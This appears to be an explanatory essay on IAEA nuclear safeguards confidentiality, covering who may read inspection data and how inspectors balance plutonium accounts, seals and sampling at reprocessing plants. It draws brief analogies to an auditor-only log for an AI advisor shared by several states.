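# IAEA safeguards confidentiality and the case for an auditor-only log of a shared AI advisor

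## Nuclear safeguards and the question about a shared AI advisor

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna. It promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations, laboratories and fuel plants to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, combine bookkeeping with inspections, cameras, seals and laboratory analysis. They give the IAEA detailed knowledge of the nuclear industry in almost every country, but other governments and the public mostly see only a short yearly statement of its conclusions. States that shared one powerful AI system would similarly have to decide who may read its answers and who must rely on someone else's account of them.

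### Why states accept inspection

The Agency grew out of US President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to the United Nations. Its founding treaty, the Statute, entered into force on 29 July 1957. A state must consent to safeguards, usually by concluding a separate agreement; joining the Agency is not enough, as Rockwood (2013) explains in *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards*. The Statute alone gives inspectors no right of entry, so everything they learn depends on that consent. The Statute also requires the Agency to work with "due observance of the sovereign rights of States" (IAEA, 2026).

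Most governments agreed because of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. The treaty treats China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help any other state make them. All other parties are non-nuclear-weapon states. They promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and Article III requires them to let the Agency verify that they keep this promise. In exchange, they keep access to civilian nuclear technology, some of which the Agency helps supply. They also benefit from each other's promises, because giving up nuclear weapons is much less risky for a country whose neighbours have given them up too and have inspectors in their plants.

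The main legal instrument is the comprehensive safeguards agreement, which follows the Agency's model text, INFCIRC/153. Under it, a state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all peaceful activities under its control, wherever they take place. The state declares what it has and the Agency checks the declaration, but a government that meant to cheat might leave some material out. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement whose model text (INFCIRC/540) the Board of Governors approved in 1997, reduces this risk by giving inspectors more information and access to more places.

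The agreement aims to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in good time, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's summary in *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. It does not aim to account for every gram. A significant quantity is the approximate amount that could be enough to make a bomb, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms.

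### The parties

The inspected state is the country whose material and plants the Agency checks. It acts through plant operators, who keep the books, and a national authority, which compiles them and reports to Vienna. The other party is the Secretariat, the Agency's staff under its Director General. According to the IAEA's brochure on safeguards, almost 850 people from 95 countries do this work, including more than 275 inspectors. An inspected state therefore opens its plants to foreigners, some of them perhaps from countries it distrusts. It has some protection because the Agency consults it before designating inspectors to work there.

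The Secretariat reports to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board can find a state in non-compliance with its agreement, call on it to correct this, and report it to all members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. It can also recommend that the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all member states, suspend the state's privileges as a member. These powers make the Board the natural audience for detailed evidence, but its members are governments that have reactor vendors to promote and are sometimes military adversaries of the state under discussion. They learn whatever the Secretariat tells the Board. The other member states and the public are wider audiences beyond the Board.

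Each year the Director General sends the Board a Safeguards Implementation Report covering all states. Most of it stays restricted. The short part that gives the conclusions, the Safeguards Statement, needs the Board's approval to be published. In June 2026 the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, in *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026), asked for the release of the Statement and its background summary. The Board can also derestrict a whole document, making it public, as it did with a resolution on Iran on 10 June 2026, the day it adopted the resolution.

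### The scale of the system

In 2025 the Agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states. It collected nearly 1,000 samples, ran nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and verified more than 24,000 seals. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports these totals from a video the Agency showed at its safeguards symposium in November 2026.

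The Safeguards Statement for 2025, which the Agency published in June 2026, summarizes all this activity in a few standard sentences. Their wording depends on which agreements a state has in force, and small differences matter a good deal. The table follows the wording the IAEA used in its summary of the previous year's Statement.

| Agreements in force | What the Agency concludes |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities (the "broader conclusion") |
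| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation still open | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement only | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Agreement for specific items only (India, Israel and Pakistan, all outside the NPT) | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary agreement (the five nuclear-weapon states) | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreement allows |
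| Outdated protocol for states with little or no nuclear material | No conclusion |

For 2025 the Agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 states. Another 63 had both agreements in force but were still waiting for it, according to the EU statement to the Board in June 2026. For those 63, the Agency vouches for the material it knows about but cannot yet say that no other material exists.

### Why states want secrecy, and why others want assurance

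The Agency needs the design of each plant, its operating records and a running account of its material. A company that has spent decades improving an enrichment plant, which concentrates the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, does not want competitors to see its drawings. Publishing them would also be dangerous, because the same machines can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, and the design would help a government that wanted to break its promise under the NPT. An inventory listing the form, amount and location of a country's plutonium would be just as useful to a thief.

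It would also help an air force choose targets. Military attacks struck several of Iran's declared nuclear facilities in June 2025. When the Agency pressed for reports on those sites and access to them, Iran replied in February 2026 that "acts of aggression and the continuation of threats" had made normal safeguards legally untenable, as the IAEA (2026) told the Board. The Director General had already offered to take Iran's security concerns into account in arranging access, provided that both sides kept to the agreement, according to another IAEA (2026) report to the Board. Whatever Iran's motives, a state under bombardment has a reason for silence unrelated to trade secrets. A state hiding a weapons programme would also benefit from silence, and an outsider cannot easily tell the two cases apart.

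That is why other states want assurance from somebody who has been inside. The nuclear industry wants it too. *Viewpoint* (Madden, 2026) quotes Sama Bilbao y León, head of the World Nuclear Association, as crediting safeguards with giving "governments, investors and communities confidence". Many inspected states also want this assurance, because a clean result is worth advertising. In November 2026, for example, the United Arab Emirates publicised its fourth broader conclusion in a row. *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* (Rasheed, 2026) notes that the result also has a practical benefit, because it allows the Agency to streamline its verification work in the country.

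Not everyone is satisfied with a bare conclusion. In June 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a research group that follows Iran's nuclear programme, complained that the Agency still reported little more about the bombed sites than a list of those "affected by the attacks". The Institute wanted the Board to instruct the Agency to tell member states more of what it observes.

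### Data, conclusion and proof

Arguments about openness need to separate the inspection data, the conclusion the Agency draws from them, and the proof that the conclusion is sound. A state can have good reasons to withhold the data but none to withhold the conclusion. It is harder to decide whether to disclose the proof, because it usually draws on the data.

In Japan, a large amount of safeguards data leads to a one-sentence conclusion. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's annual safeguards report, *我が国における令和７年（２０２５年）の保障措置活動の実施結果* (2026), some 2,177 holders of internationally controlled material filed 4,958 accounting reports with the regulator in 2025. The regulator forwarded the required ones to the Agency through the foreign ministry. The data also include inspectors' measurements, camera footage and samples. The conclusion is that all nuclear material in Japan remained in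 peaceful activities. Japan has received that conclusion every year since 2004, as Shimizu (2026) told the Board in *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*.

The proof is what a sceptic would need to check the step from the reports to the sentence. The IAEA compares its accounting work to a bank audit. An inspector compares a plant's own records with what the state has reported to Vienna, then verifies that the material is physically there. Before drawing a conclusion, the Agency must have done enough of this work, weighed everything it knows about the state, and dealt with any discrepancy. A sceptic would want to know which plants the inspectors visited, how they measured, and how they explained the figures that did not match. If Japan's 4,958 reports were published, a reader would learn what the operators had claimed but would still have to trust someone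 about what was in the containers.

Most governments never see the proof, so they rely on indirect grounds for trusting the Agency's conclusions. One is that the Agency sometimes declines to draw a conclusion. In 2024 it applied safeguards for 190 states and drew conclusions for 175. The other 15 had the outdated protocol, which gives inspectors too little information. If the Agency passed every state every year, readers would learn nothing from its conclusions. But its willingness to withhold them is still fairly weak evidence, because its inspectors might still miss a well-hidden diversion.

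Iran shows what happens when the Agency stops receiving data. The Director General told the Board in June 2026 that the Agency had gone almost a year without access to the facilities hit in the 2025 attacks and had lost track of the nuclear material there, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (IAEA, 2026). The Agency drew no conclusion about that material. Two days after the statement, the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to adopt the resolution in IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), which records that the Agency cannot verify that no diversion has taken place. This is neither a finding that Iran diverted material nor a finding that it did not. The Board had found Iran in non-compliance a year earlier, but for failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities.

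### A shared AI advisor

Suppose several states jointly control a shared AI advisor, a highly capable AI that answers their questions. One member asks it for a cheaper way to make a vaccine. Another asks for the weak points in its own power grid, or in a neighbour's. The members could publish every answer, let each answer stay private to the state that asked, or keep an auditor-only log, a complete record of questions and answers that independent auditors may read and the other members may not. The log is closest to IAEA safeguards, in which inspectors see a state's records and everyone else gets a conclusion.

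Publication would expose misuse, such as the question about the neighbour's grid. It would give every member the benefit of the vaccine method, which matters if they all own the system that found it. It would also let outsiders check that the advisor serves its members honestly, without having to trust whoever runs it. But publication would reveal the weak points of a power grid to everyone. Private answers avoid that danger but give up all of those benefits. Auditors with a complete log could plausibly catch misuse. Sharing the benefit is harder, and safeguards offer little guidance on it, since they give other states reassurance about a plant but never its know-how. Checking by outsiders raises the same problem as the Agency's yearly sentence on Japan, because the auditors can publish a conclusion but would need some way to support it without opening the log.

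## The rules on who may read inspection data

The rules on who may read what inspectors learn are in the Agency's Statute, the model safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol. They grew more detailed over forty years, as states gave the Agency more information and worried more about leaks.

### The Statute and the model agreement

Article VII.F of the Statute forbids the Director General and the staff to disclose any industrial secret or other confidential information they learn through their official duties. IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021) contains a letter of complaint in which Iran's ambassador quotes the article, along with a long list of the Agency's other confidentiality rules. This duty does not extend to the diplomats on the Board, who are not staff and who receive Board papers lawfully.

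The IAEA's model agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153, puts the duty of confidentiality on the Agency as a whole. Paragraph 5 requires the Agency to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. It also bars the Agency from publishing any information it obtains in carrying out the agreement, or passing it to any state, organisation or person. This ban is much wider than the duty to protect secrets, and applies to the number of fuel rods in a university's training reactor as well as to a centrifuge drawing.

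As exceptions, Paragraph 5 lets the Agency give "specific information" to the Board and to staff who need it for their safeguards work, but only as far as the Agency's own responsibilities require. The paragraph has no test for how far that is, and people can disagree about it in good faith. A Director General who suspects a violation will want to give the Board the detail it needs to judge the case, while the state under suspicion will think a sentence or two would have been enough. Iran, for example, argues that the Agency's reports about it contain far too much detail.

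The public can receive only "summarized information" on nuclear material, and only if the Board decides to publish it and the states directly concerned agree. A state can agree in advance. According to Iran's letter, the technical arrangements attached to its safeguards agreement allow the Agency to publish the amounts and types of nuclear material in Iran and a list of the facilities that hold it.

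These rules don't stop a state from publishing its own figures, because paragraph 5 binds the Agency. Japan's regulator, for example, publishes a yearly account of safeguards in Japan.

Paragraph 8 protects secrets by limiting what the Agency holds. The Agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs to do its job, including information about plant design. If a state regards a design as particularly sensitive, it can ask the Agency to examine the documents on the state's own premises. The drawings then stay at the plant, provided that inspectors can readily examine them again. This keeps them from leaking from the Agency's headquarters in Vienna, but an analyst there who wants to compare a drawing with a new satellite image has to send somebody to the plant.

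A state also has some say over who reads its information. Under paragraph 9, it can object to an inspector when the Agency proposes them or at any later time, and the Agency must then propose someone else. If a state's repeated refusals impede inspections, the matter can go to the Board.

### What Committee 24 added

These rules dated from a time when inspectors mainly checked declared material in declared plants. After the discoveries in Iraq in 1991, the Agency also wanted to know what each building on a nuclear site was for, what research a state was doing without nuclear material, and what the state planned for the next ten years. In June 1996 the Board set up a committee, known as Committee 24, to draft what became the Additional Protocol. Sixty-one states took part. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010),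 written for the US Department of Energy, reconstructs the talks from the meeting records.

The Secretariat's first draft had no article on confidentiality and relied on paragraph 5. Mexico asked for one in March 1996, and a later draft included a single sentence requiring the Agency to maintain "a stringent regime". At the committee's first meeting, in July, Japan pointed out that the amount of confidential information would grow considerably and that the draft contained no mechanism to protect it. Japan wanted the Secretariat to work out something comparable to the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex on confidentiality, which set out principles and procedures.

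Other delegations mostly agreed on the need but disagreed about who should act after a leak. Germany proposed that every member state treat a breach by an Agency employee as a violation of its own secrecy laws, which would have brought in national courts. Brazil wanted the Agency and the injured state to use all available means against the people involved. Spain noted that there had never been a problem, but wanted the protocol to specify the Agency's responsibility if it failed. In October Korea proposed an independent commission of a few states to monitor the regime and check that inspectors followed the rules.

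The Secretariat accepted that the article needed more detail but resisted putting the practical measures into the protocol, because they would need constant updating and a treaty text is hard to change. It also told the committee it was considering penalty clauses for the staff regulations, similar to those under the chemical weapons treaty.

Brazil observed that an inspector who broke confidentiality after leaving the Agency would be difficult to prosecute. Rosenthal and colleagues read the record as showing that Brazil tried to use this to limit what states had to hand over. If nobody can punish a leak, giving inspectors less information is the surest protection, but it would have defeated the purpose of the new protocol. The committee instead kept the wider duty to report and strengthened the secrecy rules. It also agreed on managed access, which lets a state shield certain details during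 a visit.

In January 1997 the committee debated the article's scope. The October draft had treated procedures for breaches as part of the conditions of staff employment. Germany objected that the procedures should extend beyond employment, and the next draft listed them separately. This matters because people other than employees can leak information. The October draft also covered all confidential information that reached the Agency, whether or not it came through the new protocol. The United Kingdom proposed cutting the words that said so, since it thought the article was meant only for information gathered under the protocol. Germany, Iran, the United States, Turkey and Nigeria wanted one regime for all confidential information, and the wording stayed.

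The result was Article 15. It requires the Agency to maintain a stringent regime against disclosure, including:

- general principles and measures for handling confidential information;
- conditions of staff employment that protect it;
- procedures for breaches and alleged breaches.

The Board must approve this regime and review it periodically.

Two Board documents set out the regime. The Secretariat submitted the first, GOV/2897, in February 1997, while the committee was still at work. In March the Board "generally endorsed" it but asked for a supplement, as IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997) records. A group of experts chaired by Steven McIntosh, an Australian, discussed a draft of the supplement on 6 November. The Secretariat submitted the final version, GOV/2959, eight days later, and the Board adopted it.

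According to Iran's letter, the two documents start from the Agency's general task of spreading knowledge about peaceful nuclear energy and treat safeguards as an area where it must limit what it shares. They also give a state the right to ask the Agency to classify a particular document as safeguards confidential, and the Agency may not declassify it without that state's consent.

Article 15 omits much of what delegations had asked for. It does not oblige states to change their laws, as Germany wanted, or define the Agency's liability, as Spain wanted. Japan's proposal for a yearly report to the Board became a request to keep the Board "periodically informed", and the Secretariat sent follow-up papers in 1998, 1999 and 2002. Korea's proposal for a commission failed, and in 2021 Iran was still asking the Agency to consider one, citing the body that handles confidentiality disputes under the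 chemical weapons treaty.

The missing commission is probably the most serious of these gaps. Without it, the Secretariat runs the regime and the Board reviews it. Both the Secretariat and the Board's members, who receive confidential reports, are possible sources of a leak. An inspected state that suspects either of them has no independent body within the Agency to turn to.

### What the Agency can do about a leak

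The staff regulations set out employees' duties in more detail than the Statute does. Under Regulation 1.06, which Iran's letter quotes in full, employees may not share non-public information they know through their position with any person or government, unless their duties require it or the Director General authorises it. They may not use such information for private advantage, and they need the Director General's written approval to publish anything based on it.

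These duties continue after the employee leaves. Departing staff must affirm that they are not taking confidential safeguards documents and promise not to pass on or exploit what they know. The same rules therefore bind a retired inspector who goes to work for a reactor vendor or writes a memoir.

The Agency can discipline serving employees who break its confidentiality rules, and the threat of losing a career in Vienna is a real deterrent. It has much less power over former employees. The Agency has no police or criminal court, so only a state can prosecute, and that state would need jurisdiction over the person and a law that covers the disclosure. Agency staff also have legal immunities for their official work, which could complicate a case. Germany's proposal would have put a law against such disclosures in place in every member state, but it would not have solved the other problems.

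It is hard to prove who leaked inspection data. The plant operator and the national authority usually hold the same figures as the Agency, and if the figures are in a Board report, dozens of governments have them too. A newspaper that prints them will not normally reveal its source. Evidence that could identify the leaker, such as a record of who opened which file, may also be confidential.

A state harmed by a leak can also bring a claim against the Agency. Under paragraph 17 of the IAEA model agreement, claims over damage from the implementation of safeguards must be settled under international law. If negotiation fails, the dispute can go to three arbitrators, whose decision is binding. This might compensate a state for a leaked trade secret if it could show that the leak came from the Agency and put a monetary value on the loss. Compensation would not help much if the leak had helped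 an enemy choose bombing targets.

It is hard to know how often confidential safeguards information leaks. Rosenthal and colleagues knew of no case, up to 2010, in which the Agency had violated its duty under paragraph 5. Yet Iran had complained as early as 2005 that confidential reports about it regularly reached the press before the Board met. Both could be true, because the Agency is not in breach when a government passes a Board report to a journalist. By 2021 Iran was also complaining about former staff, and asked for a mechanism to deal with such complaints. Article 15 requires procedures for alleged breaches but lets the Secretariat and the Board decide what to do and who should do it.

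### Who reads what in practice

The inspected state knows what it has declared, but it does not automatically learn how the Agency assessed it. Under Article 10 of the Additional Protocol, the Agency must tell the state about its activities there within 60 days of carrying them out. If the Agency has raised a question or an inconsistency with the state, it must report the result within 30 days of establishing it. It must also give the state its conclusions once a year.

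During the negotiations Argentina asked for the analysis behind the conclusions as well, but the committee did not include it. The Secretariat explained that under the existing agreements it did not normally report detailed inspection results unless it found a discrepancy or other problem. So even a compliant state may receive a conclusion about its own plants without the full reasoning.

Inside the Agency, access depends on a person's work. The Secretariat uses an authorisation system to control who can open which safeguards files, and it trains staff to classify and handle them. It can also separate the data from the name of the state. When it introduced routine swipe sampling of plants in the 1990s, it arranged for the samples to stay anonymous throughout the analysis, according to the IAEA's 1997 report. An analyst can measure the uranium particles on a swipe accurately without knowing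 which country it came from.

Paragraph 5 has an exception for the Board but none for the other member states. In practice, those states can read Board documents too. The Secretariat distributes the documents through GovAtom, a restricted website. Iran said the site had more than 1,000 users, from all member states, and that some had kept their accounts after leaving their country's mission in Vienna. These are the claims of an aggrieved party, but a system with users from every member government reaches many more states than the 35 on the Board.

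| Reader | What the reader receives | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected state | Notices of activities, answers to questions the Agency raised, and conclusions about itself | Usually no detailed results unless something is wrong |
| Authorised Agency staff | Inspection data, declarations and analysis | Only what their safeguards work requires; secrecy continues after they leave |
| Board of Governors | The full yearly report and special reports on particular states | Only what the Agency's responsibilities require |
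| All member states | In practice, Board documents on GovAtom | Paragraph 5 has no exception for them |
| Public | The Safeguards Statement, its background section and any other document the Board releases | Publishing summaries of nuclear material also needs the consent of the states concerned |

### What the 2018 report shows

Outsiders usually cannot see how much more the Board receives than the public, but they can for one year because a copy of IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) is on the website Arms Control Law, still marked "Restricted Distribution". The report is more than 90 pages long. The Director General invited the Board to release the Safeguards Statement and the section "Background to the Safeguards Statement and Summary", which together take up the first 21 pages.

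The Statement is just over a page long and gives the number of states in each legal category and the standard conclusion for each. The Agency drew the broader conclusion for 70 states and was still evaluating another 59 that had an Additional Protocol. The background section lists the states by name, so a reader can look up the conclusion for any country. It also explains how the Agency reaches its conclusions and covers a few difficult cases. For example, inspectors had not been able to enter North Korea since 2009, but the section describes signs that a reactor at Yongbyon ran until mid-August 2018 and then intermittently until November.

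The restricted sections mostly show how much work the Agency did in each state, what that work cost and what went wrong. They contain no conclusions that contradict the public ones.

| Subject | In the sections for release | In the restricted sections |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 2,195 worldwide | Figures by state, including 311 in Japan, 240 in Canada, 182 in Germany and none in Mali |
| Nuclear material | 212,814 significant quantities worldwide | Amounts by type of material and group of states |
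| Difficulties | General descriptions, such as access restrictions in "a number of States" | How common many of the problems were, without naming the states |
| Costs | €138.6 million from the regular budget | Estimates by state, including €18.6 million for Japan and €17.0 million for Iran |

About a quarter of states had no established safeguards authority or responsive contact, and in another quarter the authority did not respond satisfactorily to the Agency's requests. Around a fifth restricted which inspectors could come, as paragraph 9 allows, and about a tenth caused problems over visas. Some limited what inspectors could do, for example by not letting them take environmental samples. Twenty-four states with an Additional Protocol submitted none of the declarations it requires, and 17 of these had never submitted any.

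The restricted part also mentions that some plants measured their material badly or with a bias. As a result, the Agency found statistically significant amounts of "material unaccounted for", the difference between what the books show and what is physically there. In a plant that handles powders and liquids, poor measurement can produce such a gap even if nobody stole anything. A reader of the public sections would not know that this had happened at any plant.

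The Board cannot tell from this part of the report which plants or states these were, but the appendix gives some clues. According to its table, the Agency received no physical inventory listings that year from Turkey, which had six nuclear facilities under safeguards, but received three from Jordan, which had two. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a late report, but someone who wanted to know which states had fallen behind could start with that column.

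Grouping states' nuclear material doesn't reliably hide what each state holds either. In 2017 one group of five states held 2,861 significant quantities. Kuwait and Switzerland then moved to another group, and the three that remained (Jordan, Liechtenstein and Turkey) held one significant quantity at the end of 2018. Kuwait has no nuclear facilities. Although the report gives no separate figure for Switzerland, a reader can therefore infer that it held roughly 2,860, unless one of the other three had shipped away a large stock in the meantime.

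### Should the Agency publish more?

The best argument for publishing more is that it would make the Agency's conclusions more informative. At present a citizen can learn the Agency's conclusion that all nuclear material in Japan remained in peaceful activities, but not that 311 inspections supported it. Inspection figures would also help outsiders see whether the Agency treats similar states alike. The Agency says it has procedures to ensure consistency, but outsiders cannot check this without seeing the inspection effort for each state.

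Inspection totals for each country are easy to misread. Canada had about half as many facilities as Germany but more inspections. This is probably because many Canadian reactors refuel while they are running, so inspectors have to follow fuel that moves throughout the year, rather than because the Agency distrusts Canada. Mali had no inspections because it had no nuclear facilities. The Agency would have to publish explanations with the numbers, and some would involve details of particular plants. That is a reason to publish the totals carefully, but it does not seem a good reason to withhold them, since a yearly figure would do little to help a potential cheat predict when the next inspector will arrive.

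The case for publishing the costs is even stronger. Governments pay for safeguards with public money, and an estimate of what the Agency spends in a country exposes no industrial process. Japan and Iran together accounted for about 29 per cent of the costs that the Agency could assign to individual states. Publishing this might cause some awkward arguments, but taxpayers elsewhere are entitled to ask why, and the reasons are hardly secret. Japan has many large plants, while Iran's case involves a special monitoring agreement and a long dispute.

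Naming the states behind the difficulties is more contentious. Public embarrassment might persuade a government to issue visas or submit its declarations, and naming the states would give other countries a fairer picture of how well safeguards work there. But the Agency depends on cooperation, and a small ministry that has missed a deadline might respond better to training than to publicity. Publication could also make an administrative failure look like evidence of a weapons programme.

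The quiet approach has not worked very well, though. The IAEA report describes only modest improvements in national authorities' performance over several years. In each of the five years to 2018, more than 30 per cent of states with an Additional Protocol had problems with their declarations, and for nearly half of these states the problem persisted. A reasonable compromise would be to warn a state privately and name it only if it failed to act within, say, two years. The Board may well reject this, since some of its own members might be named.

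Publishing amounts of nuclear material by state raises the hardest legal problem, because paragraph 5 requires the consent of the states concerned. Some would refuse, and the Swiss example shows that withholding only their figures would not protect them. If the Agency published a regional total and the figures for all but one state in the region, anyone could calculate the missing figure. The Agency would also have to withhold some totals, or combine the reluctant state's figure with those of other states that wanted secrecy.

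## How inspectors check a plutonium plant's books without publishing them

A reprocessing plant chops up spent reactor fuel, dissolves it in acid and separates the plutonium from the uranium and the radioactive waste. Inspectors can count the fuel assemblies that arrive, but they have to rely on measurements for the plutonium, which flows through tanks and pipes as a solution. Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002) put the capacity of one such plant, at Rokkasho in northern Japan, at up to 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, or a thousand significant quantities. The operator has to account to the Agency for all its plutonium without letting competitors, thieves or other governments read the accounts.

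### From the drawings to the ledger

A state must give the IAEA preliminary design information as soon as it decides to authorise construction of a plant. According to the IAEA's 2019 guide for designers of reprocessing plants, inspectors photograph the site during construction and later walk through the building with detailed plans, looking for features missing from the drawings. An extra pipe, for example, could carry plutonium around the measuring instruments.

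The design also determines where inspectors measure. They divide the plant into material balance areas, zones where the operator can establish how much plutonium enters, leaves and remains. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), a state can request a special area around a process step involving commercially sensitive information. Inspectors can then measure what goes in and comes out without studying the equipment in between.

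The operator records every batch and transfer in grams of plutonium and keeps the weighing records and laboratory results behind each entry. The national authority must report each month's changes in stock to the IAEA within 30 days of the month's end. When the operator takes a physical inventory by measuring everything on hand, the authority has 30 days to send the IAEA the resulting balance and a list of every batch.

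Inspectors check that the ledger agrees with the state's reports, then take their own measurements, which they could not always do. When the Agency first inspected a reprocessing plant, at West Valley in New York State in 1969, its inspectors mostly watched the operator work and copied readings from the operator's instruments, according to Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*. The plant's commercial customers had money depending on the results, so their agents began sending diluted samples to independent laboratories. The Agency later adopted this practice, and its laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria now analyses samples from the plants it inspects.

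### Material unaccounted for

Once the operator has taken the inventory, inspectors can calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose the plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, takes in 8,000 kg with the spent fuel, sends out 7,900 kg in product and waste, and finds 590 kg at the end. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is 10 kg. In a store of intact fuel assemblies, any figure other than zero would point to a mistake or diversion. A reprocessing plant almost never gets zero, because all four amounts contain measurement errors. A negative MUF, an apparent gain of plutonium, is also normal.

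Whether 10 kg is a lot depends on the size of those errors. For a plutonium reprocessing plant, the IAEA glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 1 per cent. This is one standard deviation, so if no plutonium has been diverted, the plant's MUF should fall within 1 per cent of its throughput in about two years out of three. The Agency set the figure in the 1970s from operating experience and kept it in the glossary's 2022 edition. For a throughput of 8,000 kg, one standard deviation is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

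Inspectors therefore need a threshold above which they treat the MUF as an alarm. If they accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest years, and the errors follow a normal distribution, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kg. A diversion of exactly 132 kg would exceed it only half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. To set off the alarm 95 per cent of the time, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger:

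(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

That is about 33 significant quantities. The Agency generally prefers a lower false alarm rate, such as 1 per cent, which raises the amount to about 318 kg. Even with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, someone who took one significant quantity would set off the alarm in about 6 per cent of years, hardly more often than an honest operator.

The same percentage causes much less trouble at a small plant. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a Japanese group critical of the country's plutonium programme, reported in its *Data* that an older plant at Tokai separated 259 kg in 2004, and expected test runs at Rokkasho to separate about 3.5 tons. Ehinger and Johnson estimated that a German plant at Karlsruhe, which closed in 1990, produced around 300 kg a year. The table applies the 1 per cent figure to each.

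| Plant | Plutonium | One standard deviation | Loss detectable 95% of the time, with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokai, 2004 | 259 kg | 2.6 kg | 8.5 kg (about 1 significant quantity) |
| Karlsruhe, typical year | 300 kg | 3 kg | 10 kg (about 1) |
| Rokkasho, planned test runs | 3,500 kg | 35 kg | 115 kg (about 14) |
| Plant with 8,000 kg a year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg (about 33) |

Bookkeeping alone could just about protect a plant of Tokai's size, but it is nowhere near enough for one of Rokkasho's.

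One remedy is to close the books more often. If the 1 per cent uncertainty also held for each month's balance, inspectors at the large plant could detect a sudden loss of about 22 kg. But someone who removed 8 kg evenly over a year would take less than 0.7 kg a month, far too little to detect. Adding up the monthly results helps only if the errors are random and so tend to cancel out. A gauge that always reads half a per cent low is wrong in the same direction every month, so its errors add up. CNIC raised the similar concern that losses below one significant quantity each year can exceed that amount over several years.

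Inaccurate measurements make it easier for an operator to hide a loss, so the Agency cannot simply accept the operator's own estimate of its accuracy. According to ESARDA, the European association for safeguards research, the Agency has a database that pairs more than 30 years of inspectors' measurements with the values that states declared. It uses the differences to estimate the size of the measurement errors.

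### Measuring a quarter of the containers

The balance is meant to catch a diverter who keeps honest records of what remains, because the missing plutonium then appears as material unaccounted for (MUF). If the diverter instead takes plutonium from storage and leaves the ledger unchanged, the books balance but some containers hold less than the ledger shows. Inspectors can discover this only by measuring containers.

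They do not have to measure all of them. Suppose a store has N containers and a diverter has falsified d of them. If inspectors choose n containers at random, the chance that a particular one escapes measurement is 1 − n/N. The chance that all the falsified ones escape is approximately:

(1 − n/N)^d

This is only approximate because each container that escapes slightly changes the odds for the others. If the inspectors accept a probability β of missing every falsified container, they set the expression equal to β and solve for n:

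n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

If the store holds 200 containers with 1 kg of plutonium in each, a diverter has to empty eight of them to collect 8 kg, so d = 8. If the inspectors accept a 10 per cent chance of missing all eight, β = 0.1 and n comes to about 50, a quarter of the store. The Agency commonly uses the formula with target detection probabilities of 20, 50 or 90 per cent, depending on how much assurance it wants.

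The formula gives such a small sample because a violation has to involve many items. If a single container held 8 kg, d would be 1 and inspectors would have to measure 180 of the 200 for the same assurance. An auditor searching an AI system's log for one dangerous answer would face the same problem.

A careful diverter might instead take a tenth of the plutonium from each of 80 containers. The formula then requires only about six measurements, but they must be precise enough to detect a 10 per cent shortage, which a quick test for the presence of plutonium would miss. The Agency can therefore split its sample, checking many containers quickly and measuring a few precisely.

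The operator also must not know in advance which containers the inspectors will choose. Otherwise it could refill those containers, perhaps with plutonium borrowed from another plant. Some operators send figures on their activities, often daily, to a secure electronic mailbox, and inspectors then arrive at short notice on random dates. These operators therefore have to commit to their figures before they know whether anyone will check them.

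### Seals, cameras and continuous monitoring

Sampling works well for containers in a store, but it does not resolve the 80 kg uncertainty in the tanks and pipes. The Agency addresses that uncertainty with devices that detect movement or tampering. These devices do not become less sensitive as the amount of plutonium grows, so a seal on a storeroom works equally well whether the room contains 100 kg or ten tons.

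The simplest seals have a unique number and distinctive markings, which inspectors check for signs of replacement or damage. Electronic seals monitor a loop of cable and record every opening. Inspectors also have to examine the container and how the seal is attached, since somebody could cut a hole in the back of the container without touching the seal. If everything is intact, they can rely on last year's measurement instead of repeating it.

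The process area is harder to monitor because the plutonium has to keep moving. At Karlsruhe, inspectors were on duty or on call around the clock, and they copied readings by hand from the chart recorders of 25 tanks. When plutonium solution left one tank, the level somewhere else should have risen. The operator owned the recorders, but Ehinger and Johnson argue that coordinating false readings on so many of them would have taken great effort. Inspectors used the records several times to resolve discrepancies or confirm the operator's declarations.

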